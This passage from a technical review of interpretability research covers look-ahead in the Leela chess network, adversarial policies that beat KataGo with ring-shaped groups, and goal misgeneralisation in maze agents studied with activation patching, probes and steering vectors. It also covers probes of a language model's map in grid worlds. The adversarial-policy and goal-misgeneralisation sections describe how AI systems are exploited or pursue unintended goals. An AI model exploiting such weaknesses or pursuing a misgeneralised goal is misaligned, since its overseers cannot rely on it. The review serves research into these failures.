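This procedure has two weaknesses. First, the weak network has only 390,000 parameters, compared with Leela's 109 million, so it may miss cues that a better network could use without looking ahead. Second, the procedure uses Leela's own output to judge whether the best move has changed. If Leela wrongly switches away from a move that still wins, as could happen with an edit like the g2 pawn, patching can still show which activations caused the switch, but not that they contain correct information about the line. Running Stockfish on the edited positions would have addressed this second weakness.

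Leela normally receives earlier board positions as input along with the current one. Editing only the current board would make it inconsistent with that history, so Jenner and colleagues first trained Leela further until it played equally well without the history.

### Patching the square of a later move

Leela is a transformer that keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues patched these activations from the edited position into the original position, one square and one layer at a time.

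In their main example, the edited square was h6, and patching it had the largest effect in an early layer. In the middle layers the most important square was h4, where the rook would give mate two moves later, and in late layers it was g6, where the knight was about to go. The effects of h6 and g6 are unsurprising, because the two positions differ only on h6 at the start, and at the end Leela calculates a move's score from the squares where it starts and finishes. The effect of h4 is interesting because the immediate move doesn't involve that square.

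The same pattern held on average over all the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square (the square where the piece lands) lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the edited square and the first move's target, averaged only 0.55.

If a move has probability *p*, its log odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A probability of 50 per cent gives log odds of 0. Subtracting 1.88 and converting back gives 1/(1 + e^1.88), or about 13 per cent. The same drop in log odds means a different drop in probability from a different starting point:

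| Probability before patching | After a drop of 0.55 | After a drop of 1.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 13% |
| 90% | 84% | 58% |

The way Jenner and colleagues selected their edits doesn't explain this result. They chose edits that affect Leela's choice, so some activations had to matter, but those activations didn't have to be on the square of a later move. In the conference version, they repeated the experiments with Leela's value output and found much the same, as expected, since the value and policy outputs share nearly all their layers.

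### How information gets from one move to another

A transformer passes information between squares through attention heads. Each head in Leela has a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which determine how much information each square receives from every other square. Leela's 360 heads have about 1.5 million such weights in total for each position.

In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, the largest weight in one layer 12 head was the one that passes information from the third move's target square to the first move's (h4 to g6 in the example). When Jenner and colleagues set only this weight to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, which is enough to lower a probability from 50 to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

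This intervention is very precise, but its result doesn't hold across all the puzzles. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player just moved to, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. In the rest, the single weight mattered less than the other 4,095 combined. The head may therefore be part of a mechanism for sacrifices.

Jenner and colleagues also looked at the patterns and found heads whose weights follow the moves of one kind of piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could help work out what a rook there would attack. To test this, they blocked the information that these heads carry from the third move's target square to any square except the one where the piece starts. They used only puzzles whose line continues after the third move, so that the move had further consequences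 to work out.

The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece or blocking a random square had little effect. This is good evidence that Leela's choice depends on what a particular piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

### Reading the third move with a probe

The last experiment used a probe to predict the third move's target square. For each candidate square *y*, the probe computes

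score(*y*) = (*U h*ᵧ) · (*V h*ₜ) + *c*

where *h*ᵧ is the list of activations on *y*, *h*ₜ is the list on the first move's target square, and *U*, *V* and *c* are learned. The square with the highest score is the prediction. This copies the way an attention head calculates its weights. The probe was right in 92 per cent of held-out puzzles after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights.

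The gap is large, but the setup made the probe's task easier. The probe gets the first move's target from Leela's output, and the filter had already removed puzzles where the reply was unclear. *U* and *V* together contain about 49,000 weights, far more than the 160 in the Sokoban probes. A random network is also a low baseline because it contains no chess knowledge. Running the same probe on the weak network would be a better comparison. If it reached 80 per cent there, most of the 92 per cent would come from knowledge that isn't enough to solve these puzzles.

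### Look-ahead or a remembered pattern

A network that considers no future moves could produce the same patching result. Once we move it to e7, the bishop already attacks h4, and the network could store that fact on h4. The network could also have learned from many games that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when the rook can safely reach h4. Patching h4 would then change its choice, just as it would in a network that works through the three moves.

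The rook-head result makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a pattern can include what a rook would attack from h4. The explanations may also differ only in degree, since a pattern that covers enough pieces, squares and exceptions would give the same answers as calculating the line.

Spoiling the same line for different reasons could separate a network that works out the line from one that only checks whether h4 is safe. With the bishop on e7, Black can take the rook. With the bishop on c1, nothing guards h4, but Black can answer the check by moving the bishop to h6, because the knight has left f4. A network that works out the line should reject the sacrifice in both cases, while one that only checks h4 should wrongly accept it in the c1 version. A network's play becomes harder to attribute to remembered patterns as the reasons it can handle become more unusual.

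### Why this doesn't cover ordinary positions

The experiments show that Leela's choice depends on later moves in some positions. How often this happens is unknown, because the filters selected positions where it was likely. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

The puzzles were unusual even before filtering, since each had only one winning move. In an ordinary middlegame, several moves may be about equally good, and the opponent may have several sensible replies. The filtering then removed puzzles that simple cues can solve, where a network has the least need to look ahead. It also raised the share of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on the square the player first moved to from 47 to 83 per cent, and the effects were generally stronger in those puzzles.

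Sandmann and colleagues found similar signs of look-ahead in 8,648 puzzles that Leela solves in an intermediate layer but not in its output, so excluding the puzzles that Leela fails matters less than it might seem.

Researchers could measure how common look-ahead is by taking random positions from games and repeating the patching wherever an engine finds a clear best line, whether or not the weak network finds it too. This sample would include many easy positions but would still leave out those with no single best line, because researchers wouldn't know the square of which later move to patch.

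### Longer lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Cruz reused the earlier puzzles for lines of up to five moves and collected about 2,200 more with seven. (Cruz gives the cutoffs for the earlier puzzles as 5 and 70 per cent for the weak network, not 10 and 50, so the exact filter is uncertain.)

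Cruz grouped the puzzles by which moves share a target square. The line in the diagram is "112", because the first two moves both land on g6 and the third lands elsewhere. The groups behaved very differently:

| Group | What happens before or on the fifth move | Effect of patching the fifth move's target square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent has just captured the piece that the player moved | Strong |
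| 11234 | The last three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | The player recaptures on the square of the opponent's last move | Very weak |

The third move showed the same order, and the layer-12 head often passed information back from the fifth move's square too. Cruz suggests that Leela uses similar mechanisms at different distances into the future, though some groups don't fit this. If Leela does, that would be evidence against it having memorised a separate rule for each distance. The layer-12 head was also more important in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in other puzzles.

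The evidence for the seventh move is much weaker. Patching the move's square had a small effect, and a probe predicted the move only slightly better than a probe on a random network did. Cruz concludes that seven moves is near Leela's limit, and says the experiments can't settle whether the behaviour is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

### Following one line and comparing several

Jenner and colleagues use "search" to mean comparing different lines of play, and they didn't test whether the network does this. A network can look ahead without searching. For example, it might compute a single promising line and use the later moves only to confirm the first.

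Cruz used puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent. Each move had to lead to a clear reply and a clear third move. The important squares had to differ between the two lines, and the edit to the position had to spoil both lines. Only about 600 of more than four million puzzles met these conditions. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely.

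This shows that later squares in both lines affect the output, but not that Leela compares the lines, because the probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose moves A and B each have 45 per cent and all other moves share 10. If patching lowers only B's raw score by 1, B's weight shrinks from 45 to about 16.6. The new total is 71.6, so A's probability rises by 18 points to 45/71.6, or 63 per cent, although nothing about A's line has changed.

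Lin and colleagues' results from the newer Leela network fit this picture of separate scores. They found the 100 features that most affected each of the two most likely moves in a position. On average, the two sets shared 7.05 per cent of their combined distinct features, or about 13 features. In positions where the network clearly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features in the same move's set by an average of 67.1 per cent, but those in the other move's set by only 1.8 per cent.

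This could be called a simple form of search, since the final step picks the move with the highest score and later moves affect the scores, though there is little sign that Leela uses what it computes about one line to reconsider another. A direct test would change the position so that only line B stops working, then check whether the activations that represent line A change before the final step.

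### Go positions where the right answer stays the same

The chess edits change the right answer but keep the shallow cues. To find the cause of a network's mistake, researchers need an edit that keeps the right answer but removes the feature they suspect misled it.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes an opponent trained to exploit KataGo, a strong Go program. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of games even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level, yet it lost to amateurs. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The opponent got KataGo to build a large group that formed a closed loop, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

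To test whether the ring itself caused the mistake, Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions, one with a complete ring and one without. They turned one into the other by changing the colour of one stone or two neighbouring stones, or by moving a stone one point. These edits changed the score by at most a point and didn't change which groups could survive or what the best moves were. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently, so their evaluations depended on something irrelevant to the result.

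Wang and colleagues then compared KataGo's activations on the two positions. In layer 26 of about 40, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board, and earlier layers showed nothing comparable. They also gave one ring position to two versions of KataGo, from before and after its developer added such positions to its training, and the same channels stood out. As a control, they changed a stone in a position where the ring was already broken. The two most prominent channels no longer stood out, so these channels don't simply respond to any changed stone.

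This narrows down where the misjudgement shows up, but it may begin earlier. The two versions of KataGo already differed noticeably from about layer 16, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the channels in layer 26 may not be the root cause. The claim that the right answer stays the same is based on Go expertise rather than a solver, but it is fairly safe because their hand-built position is simple.

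The extra training didn't remove the weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a new opponent that used a larger ring to beat a later version of KataGo in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

Wang and colleagues compared activations but didn't patch them. Since the correct evaluation is the same for both positions in a pair, one could copy the suspected channels' activations from the position with the broken ring into the one with the complete ring. If KataGo then correctly evaluated its group as about to die, the misjudgement would have to pass through those channels. If its evaluation stayed wrong, the channels' activity might only be a side effect, or the mistake might also reach the output by another route.

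## Testing what a maze agent is heading for

An agent that reaches its reward every time in training may have learned to seek something else that was always in the same place as the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with a maze game in which the agent is rewarded for reaching cheese, adapted from Procgen, a collection of randomly generated video games. In their first version, the cheese was in the top-right corner of every training maze, so seeking the cheese and seeking the corner earned the same reward. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

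They took the idea for the task from Evan Hubinger, and they call the failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent earns little reward in the new mazes because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal. The maze lets researchers check the "capably" part. An agent that follows the only shortest path to the corner is clearly not lost. (*Cheese in the corner*, a remake of the task in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), uses randomly placed blocks instead, so there may be several shortest paths and any of them counts as optimal.)

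Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within larger regions around the corner. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere as the region grew, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. In another Procgen game, where a coin normally lies at the right-hand end of the level, moving the coin in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

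Mini and colleagues looked more closely at the maze agent whose cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares. It's more interesting than an agent that ignores the cheese, because it sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

### A small maze

In the maze below, the agent (P) starts at the bottom left. C is the cheese, T is the top-right corner and # is a wall. Suppose that in training the cheese was always on T.

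```
5  .  #  .  .  T
4  .  #  .  #  #
3  .  .  D  .  .
2  .  #  #  #  .
1  P  .  .  #  C
   a  b  c  d  e
```

The shortest path to the cheese is up, up, right, right, right, right, down, down. The shortest path to the corner is up, up, right, right, up, up, right, right. Both take eight moves, and the first four are the same. The paths split at c3, marked D, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square. The agent's moves before that square don't show which of the two it is heading for.

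Suppose that some activations carry the cheese's location to the rest of the network. A researcher could erase this signal, or replace it with a signal for cheese on a5, without changing the maze image that the agent receives. If the signal is replaced, the new route leaves the old one at a3, so the test is which way the agent moves from that square.

| Situation | Agent seeks only cheese | Agent seeks only the corner | Both attract it |
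|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, at c3 | Right | Up | Right or up, depending on which is stronger |
| Cheese signal erased, at c3 | No clear preference | Up | Up |
| Cheese signal moved to a5, at a3 | Up | Right | Up if the cheese is stronger, otherwise right |

The single choice in the first row fits both an agent with one goal and an agent with two. The second row can distinguish them if the agent goes right before the edit and up after it, because an agent that sought only cheese would have no reason to prefer the corner once the cheese signal was gone.

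### Which mazes send the agent to the cheese

Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes with the cheese in its training region. They also discarded mazes without a decision square, where the cheese lies on the way to the corner or the corner lies on the way to the cheese. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time.

They then tried to predict the outcome from the layout with logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Three distances gave stable results, and the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of them was larger:

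- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

With these three inputs, the predictions were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting "cheese". So the choice isn't random, but almost a fifth of the predictions are still wrong. Leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner lowers accuracy the most, to 75.9 per cent. Leaving out either of the other two lowers it by less than a percentage point, partly because those two are closely correlated.

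The straight-line distance to the cheese is the surprising item on the list. Training discounts later rewards, so if an agent had learned to maximise reward, its behaviour would depend on how many steps away the cheese is, not on the straight-line distance through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby helps trigger the pursuit of it, but this is their least secure result. When they repeated the regression on 13 of the agents, with training regions from 3×3 to 15×15, the weight for straight-line distance was zero or positive in four of them, while the weights for the other two distances were negative in all 13.

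The number of steps may matter partly because a longer route gives the agent more chances to stray. The regression predicts whether the agent *reached* the cheese, and the agent picks its moves at random according to the policy's probabilities. In an edited maze, Mini and colleagues lengthened the route from the decision square to the cheese and kept the relevant straight-line distances the same. The agent became far less likely to turn towards the cheese at all, which straying later on the route can't explain.

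### The channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues looked at 128 channels about halfway through the network and found 11 with high activations around the cheese. When they moved the cheese, the high activations moved with it. They had picked the channels by eye, so they needed a test that could prove them wrong.

If these channels carry only the location of the cheese, replacing their activations with those from a different maze should not change the agent's behaviour, provided the cheese is in the same place in both. If the cheese in the other maze is somewhere else, the agent should act as though its own cheese were there. Across 200 mazes, swapping in activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely move at the decision square 40 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place.

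Even if the hypothesis is right, the 40 per cent needn't be 100, because the new location may lie down the same branch as the old one, or so far from the corner that the agent would have ignored real cheese there too. The 11 per cent is more of a problem. The hypothesis predicts 0, so the channels must carry something else that affects the choice.

A second measurement, in 30 mazes, compares the 11 channels with 11 others picked at random. It gives the average change in the move probabilities over every open square:

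| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, moving the cheese increases the effect of replacing the cheese channels and makes no clear difference for the random ones. But most of the effect of replacing the cheese channels remains when the cheese hasn't moved. All the changes look small because the average includes many corridor squares, where the agent has only one sensible move. Mini and colleagues suspect that they picked channels with an unusually large influence on the output, which would raise both figures in the first row.

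### Sending the agent somewhere else

Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one of these channels, number 55, to +5.5. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and headed for the part of the maze that matched the edited activation. The edited value was much higher than the channel's usual value at the cheese, which is about 0.6.

To measure the effect, they calculated a score for each target square. If the shortest path takes *t* moves and the policy gives them probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₜ, then

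score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*)

The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities, which makes short and long paths comparable. On 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 over all squares, and editing all 11 channels more gently gave 0.695.

The score is the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the path, so 0.647 does not mean that the agent gets there 65 per cent of the time. In the small maze, suppose the agent makes the right move towards the cheese with probability 0.9 everywhere except at c3, where it turns towards the cheese with probability 0.3 and towards the corner with probability 0.7. The chance of following the whole path without a wrong or wasted move is 0.9⁷ × 0.3, or 14 per cent, but the score is the eighth root of that, 0.78. A probable wrong turn at one decisive square barely lowers the score when the other seven moves are easy,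 so the score is more useful for comparing edits than for judging whether any of them works.

Mini and colleagues edited seven of the channels and measured how many steps each target lay from the path between the starting square and the top-right corner. The score was about 0.9 for targets on the path, below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away and about 0.2 at 50 steps, which is what an agent would score by choosing among its five actions with equal probability. Compared with the unedited network, the edits raised the score up to about fivefold near the path and at least somewhat at every distance. Larger mazes were also harder.

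These mazes contained no cheese, so competition with real cheese can't explain the fall with distance. The agent still seems drawn to the corner, and it often fails to reach a target that requires a long detour from the route there.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also carry information about the cheese's location outside the 11 channels.

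### Taking away the cheese and adding the corner

Mini and colleagues calculated a steering vector, the "cheese vector", by taking the activations with the agent at the start of a maze with cheese and subtracting those for the same maze without cheese. Subtracting the vector at the start proves nothing, because the result is by definition the activations without cheese. But they subtracted the same vector wherever the agent went, so the test is whether it still works at the decision square, where the activations are different.

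Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the agent mostly turned towards the corner instead. This matches the second row of the table for the small maze, the result expected from an agent attracted by both the cheese and the corner. A general disruption of the network is an unlikely explanation, because the agent's moves became incoherent when the researchers added random numbers of a similar size.

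Subtracting the cheese vector seems to remove the information that there is cheese at a particular place, rather than reduce a general desire for cheese. In several mazes, subtracting it had the same effect on every square as hiding the cheese, though in at least one it didn't. A vector from one maze also works in another only if the cheese there is within about two tiles of its original position, whereas a general desire for cheese should carry over wherever the cheese is. If the vector represented such a desire, adding it should also make the agent seek cheese more strongly. It doesn't, perhaps because the network already has the information that the vector adds.

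Turner, one of Mini's co-authors, made the top-right vector by opening a path to the extreme top-right square of a maze and subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. The formula in the paper reverses the subtraction, but the caption of its illustration matches Turner's account. In some mazes, the unedited agent heads for neither goal and stops at a dead end well below the corner. With the vector added, it went all the way to the corner.

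This vector often transfers between mazes with different layouts, though one from a small maze sent the agent to the middle of a larger maze. The vector usually has less effect in small mazes. In one maze, the agent still moved fairly sensibly with the vector at ten times its normal size, but not at 20 times. Subtracting the vector doesn't make the agent avoid the corner, and Turner can't explain why.

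Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector together made the agent ignore the cheese and go to the extreme corner, with little sign that the edits interfered with each other. Turner found that subtracting the cheese vector also worked on the other agents trained by Langosco and colleagues, except the one whose cheese was always on a single square. That agent never goes out of its way for cheese, so there was no cheese-seeking to remove.

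### A location signal or a goal

The edits are good evidence that the network contains a signal for where the cheese is, and that this signal guides its movements. Mini and colleagues also describe the 11 channels as representations of a goal, but whether they are depends on what one means by a goal. The edited agent behaves just as it would if it were still seeking the cheese but had been misinformed about its location, much as a person given a false address walks to the wrong shop without changing their mind about what to buy. An independent readout of where the network locates things would help distinguish a changed goal from a mistaken belief about location. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) obtained this kind of readout for a language model in a grid world.

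The results are harder to reconcile with a single stored goal that one can overwrite. Writing a new location into such a goal should make it possible to send the agent anywhere in the maze, and erasing it should leave the agent with no particular destination, but neither happens. A more complicated goal, such as "cheese near the corner", wouldn't explain why the agent travels to the corner when there's no cheese in the maze, although it fits the training mazes and would explain why cheese far from the corner attracts the agent less.

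Even "cheese and corner" is probably too simple a description of the agent's goals, because in some mazes the agent settles in a dead end. The agent might be following another rule that leads to the corner in most mazes, such as "keep going up and right" or "find the far end of the maze". Rotating the maze, or starting the agent in the top-right corner, would distinguish some of these possibilities.

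### Agents with more than two targets

Later work suggests that the task may explain why the cheese channels are so neat. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examines an agent for Heist, another Procgen maze game. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The study found that the same channels responded to all four objects, at different levels of activation, so no object had its own channel.

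In a cross-shaped test maze with one object in each arm and no locks, the agent could have walked straight to the gem, but it went for the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key first 94 per cent of the time. The proposed explanation is that activations normally rise as the agent collects things, so raising them all makes the game look further along, when green would be next. This doesn't explain why lowering every activation by 5.8 sent the agent to the red key 52 per cent of the time, since red is normally the last key. According to the study, such edits may work through a different mechanism from the one the agent normally uses to choose.

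In a more convincing experiment, the researchers set the activations for three arms to zero, an ordinary value, and the agent went into the fourth arm every time. When they shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever was in them. So this signal also seems to mark places worth visiting, and it doesn't depend on which object is there.

*Searching for Goals* looked unsuccessfully for a goal signal in an agent that plays a more open-ended game, Craftax. The game is two-dimensional and inspired by Minecraft, and players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Linear probes on the agent's activations predicted what it was about to pursue with high accuracy, but so did probes on the raw observations, since a player's surroundings and inventory usually make the next task obvious. The study infers that the agent has no explicit representation of its goals. The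 probe results can't support that, because the raw observations predict the next task so well that probes on the activations couldn't do noticeably better even if the agent did represent its goals. The failed attempt at steering is better evidence, since pushing the activations along the probes' directions didn't change what the agent pursued.

The study trained copies of the agent further on a new reward, such as one for killing cows, and then transferred only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy. Those weights might evaluate actions for a particular goal, or they might equally strengthen a reflex like "attack the cow in front of you". The study favours something close to the second reading.

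Without looking inside a network, one can still measure how strongly different objects attract it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, most of them on one object first and then on another. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 pairs from a set of 24, and assigned each object a score *s* such that

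probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*A − *s*B))

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.7 per cent of the rest. So the agents' preferences were fairly consistent, although they had never had to choose between two rewards in training. Agents were often still drawn to features of the first object after training on the second, which is another reason to doubt that an agent has one goal that new training replaces.

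These agents usually followed shape rather than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in a maze agent trained to reach a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Knowing the reward and the training mazes is evidently not enough to predict which feature an agent will follow, even in tasks this similar.

The preference scores could also make edits to activations easier to judge. If an agent strongly prefers a red cross to a black ring, an edit that sends it to the ring has overcome a known preference. Brown and Young looked only at behaviour, so this experiment has yet to be done.

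## Telling mistaken beliefs from mistaken choices in grid worlds

An agent that takes a wrong turn may have the wrong map, or it may have the right map and make a bad choice. A grid world helps to separate the two, because researchers can work out the best action on the true map and again on the map that a probe decodes from the agent's activations.

In the grid below, the agent (A) has to reach the goal (G), and # is a wall. The decoded map is correct except that it shows c2 as open.

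```
   True map              Decoded map
3  .  A  .  .  .         .  A  .  .  .
2  .  #  #  #  .         .  #  .  #  .
1  .  .  G  .  .         .  .  G  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e         a  b  c  d  e
```

Suppose the agent moves right. This is a mistake on the true map, because the route to the right takes seven moves and the route to the left takes five, but it is the best move on the decoded map, because right, down, down reaches the goal in three.

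The agent may have overlooked the wall at c2. But the probe could also have missed a wall that the agent's activations do represent, and the agent may have moved right simply because the goal lies in that direction. The agent's next move can help distinguish these explanations. If it takes c2 for open, it should try to go down from c3 and bump into the wall, unless it rereads the map and notices its error.

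### Decoding a language model's map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applies this double scoring to GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model receives the whole grid as text, one symbol per cell, and chooses one step at a time. The grids range in size from 7×7 to 15×15 cells, and in layout from empty rooms to mazes without loops. A* search finds the shortest routes, and an action counts as correct if it is the first step of any of them.

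The agent chose a correct action 97.3 per cent of the time on 7×7 grids and 78.7 per cent on 15×15 grids. Walls affected accuracy more than grid size did, and accuracy fell from 100 per cent in empty rooms to 66.6 per cent in mazes. Some mistakes look like bad choices rather than mistaken beliefs about the grid. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the agent picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key.

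To decode the map, the researchers took activations from three tokens at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. They trained a nonlinear probe to use these activations and a cell's coordinates to label the cell as wall, open, agent, goal or padding (which extends smaller grids to 15×15). Running the probe on every cell produces a map.

The maps were about 70 per cent accurate, peaking at 75.7 per cent on 11×11 grids. The probe found 83 to 99 per cent of goals and 72 to 100 per cent of agents, depending on grid size, but it also put these labels on neighbouring cells. When the researchers kept only the most probable cell for the goal and for the agent, accuracy fell as the grids grew, though the average error stayed below two steps. The probe was worse at finding walls. Overall accuracy dropped from 75 to 60 per cent when the probe used activations from the end of the model's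 reasoning.

These accuracies should be compared with a baseline that predicts each cell from its coordinates, without activations. The outer wall is always there, so this baseline would get 24 of the 49 cells in a 7×7 grid right.

A linear probe reached only 39.1 per cent on 11×11 grids. The probe's design is a more likely explanation than the study's, which is that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. A linear probe that receives the coordinates as inputs can assign each label to only one convex region of the grid, so it can't mark scattered walls, whatever the activations contain. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead gave a linear probe a separate output for each cell. It labelled 96.3 per cent of cells correctly on GPT-OSS-20B, compared with about 61 per cent for guessing each cell's most common label, although their maps were only 5×5.

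### Actions that suit the decoded map

The researchers then ran A* on the decoded maps, using activations from before the reasoning, and scored the same actions again:

| Grid size | Right on true map (%) | Right on decoded map (%) | Share of mistakes that were right on decoded map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| 9×9 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 |
| 11×11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| 13×13 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
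| 15×15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |

On average, 57.9 per cent of the agent's mistakes would have been correct choices if the decoded map were accurate. The study concludes that a substantial share of the failures come from inaccurate representations of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

The middle columns cast doubt on this conclusion. If the decoded maps were the agent's beliefs, and the agent acted on its beliefs, the decoded maps should predict its actions better than the true map does. They do worse on average, at 82.5 per cent compared with 86.9 per cent for the true map.

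The study's appendix also gives the reverse figure. On 7×7 grids, 86.6 per cent of the actions that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true one, compared with 61.1 per cent on 15×15 grids. Together with the table, these figures imply that roughly 86 of every 1,000 actions on 7×7 grids were right only on the true map and 13 were right only on the decoded map. On 15×15 grids the numbers were about equal, at 131 and 128. So on small grids, at least, most disagreements between the maps look like probe errors.

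A mistaken move can also be correct on a wrong map by chance. In an open room with the goal up and to the right, two of the four moves are correct. A map with the goal in a random direction would also make two moves correct, so about half of all mistakes would be correct on that map. Such chance matches should be rarer in mazes, where usually only one move is correct. The share of mistakes that were correct on the probe's map did fall, from 88.4 per cent in the most open grids with any mistakes to 37.4 per cent in mazes, but real misperceptions could produce the same pattern. A useful control would be to shift the agent and goal on the true map by random amounts as large as the probe's usual errors, then count how many mistakes are correct on the shifted maps.

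The researchers tried to allow for the probe's uncertainty by accepting actions that suited any of its 3, 5 or 10 most probable positions for the agent and goal. The decoded maps then fitted the agent's actions better than the true map did. But accepting more positions makes more actions count as right, so this result needs the same control.

### Asking the model about the walls

A follow-up study of the same model gives more direct evidence of probe error. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B whether each neighbouring cell was a wall. On 15 positions it answered every question correctly, while probes on its activations scored between 73.3 and 100 per cent, depending on the direction. In three other cases, the model had chosen to move in a blocked direction but correctly reported that it was blocked.

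Those three look like mistaken choices, but the model answered the questions in a separate run, where it may have checked a wall that it had ignored when it chose its move.

At many points during the reasoning, Okcu and colleagues also made the model commit to an action early and asked it six questions about its current state. Its preferred action changed 682 times, but the correctness of any answer changed in only 14 of these cases. Noticing or forgetting a nearby wall therefore explains few of the changes, though the questions didn't cover the rest of the route.

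They also tried to put a number on each kind of failure. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the value to the agent of taking action *a* in state *s*, and let E be an average over possible states, weighted by the probabilities a probe gives them. Then

belief–action gap = max over *b* of E[*Q*(*s*, *b*)] − E[*Q*(*s*, *a*)]

value of knowing the state = E[max over *b* of *Q*(*s*, *b*)] − max over *b* of E[*Q*(*s*, *b*)]

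where *a* is the action the agent took and *b* runs over all the actions. Suppose the probe gives a 70 per cent chance to a state where right is worth 1 and left 0, and 30 per cent to a state where the values are reversed. The agent goes left, which has an expected value of 0.3. Going right would have had 0.7, so the belief–action gap is 0.4. Knowing the state would have guaranteed 1, so that knowledge is worth another 0.3.

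On states the probes had not seen in training, the belief–action gap fell from 0.316 before reasoning to 0.199 after it, while the value of knowing the state rose from 0.384 to 0.472. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

Both numbers depend heavily on the measuring tools. The probe found the agent's exact cell only 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent after, although the prompt shows where the agent is. Much of the apparent uncertainty could therefore come from the probe rather than the agent. The researchers also estimated *Q* from the agent's own actions, and their estimate predicted 29.2 per cent of new actions before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after. A better fit alone would tend to shrink the gap.

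### Reading the next moves

The activations used to decode the maps also contain some information about the agent's future actions. The same researchers trained a small transformer to predict the agent's next ten actions from these activations. It predicted all ten at once, so it couldn't use its early predictions to guess the later ones. Its first prediction was correct 41.5 per cent of the time using activations from before the agent reasoned, and 66.5 per cent using activations from afterward. Before reasoning, its first five predictions were all correct in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guesses.

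Random guessing is a weak baseline because routes through open grids often run straight, so a predictor could beat it by picking one direction and repeating it. A larger decoder did no better overall, which is some evidence that the decoder wasn't solving the grids itself.

None of this shows that the agent uses the decoded map. To test that, the researchers moved the agent or the goal on 7×7 grids so that the best actions changed, then patched activations between the two versions. Patching a single layer never changed the chosen action in 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once did change it, but doing this at the tokens that describe the grid is nearly the same as giving the model the other grid.

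### Editing the map in smaller networks

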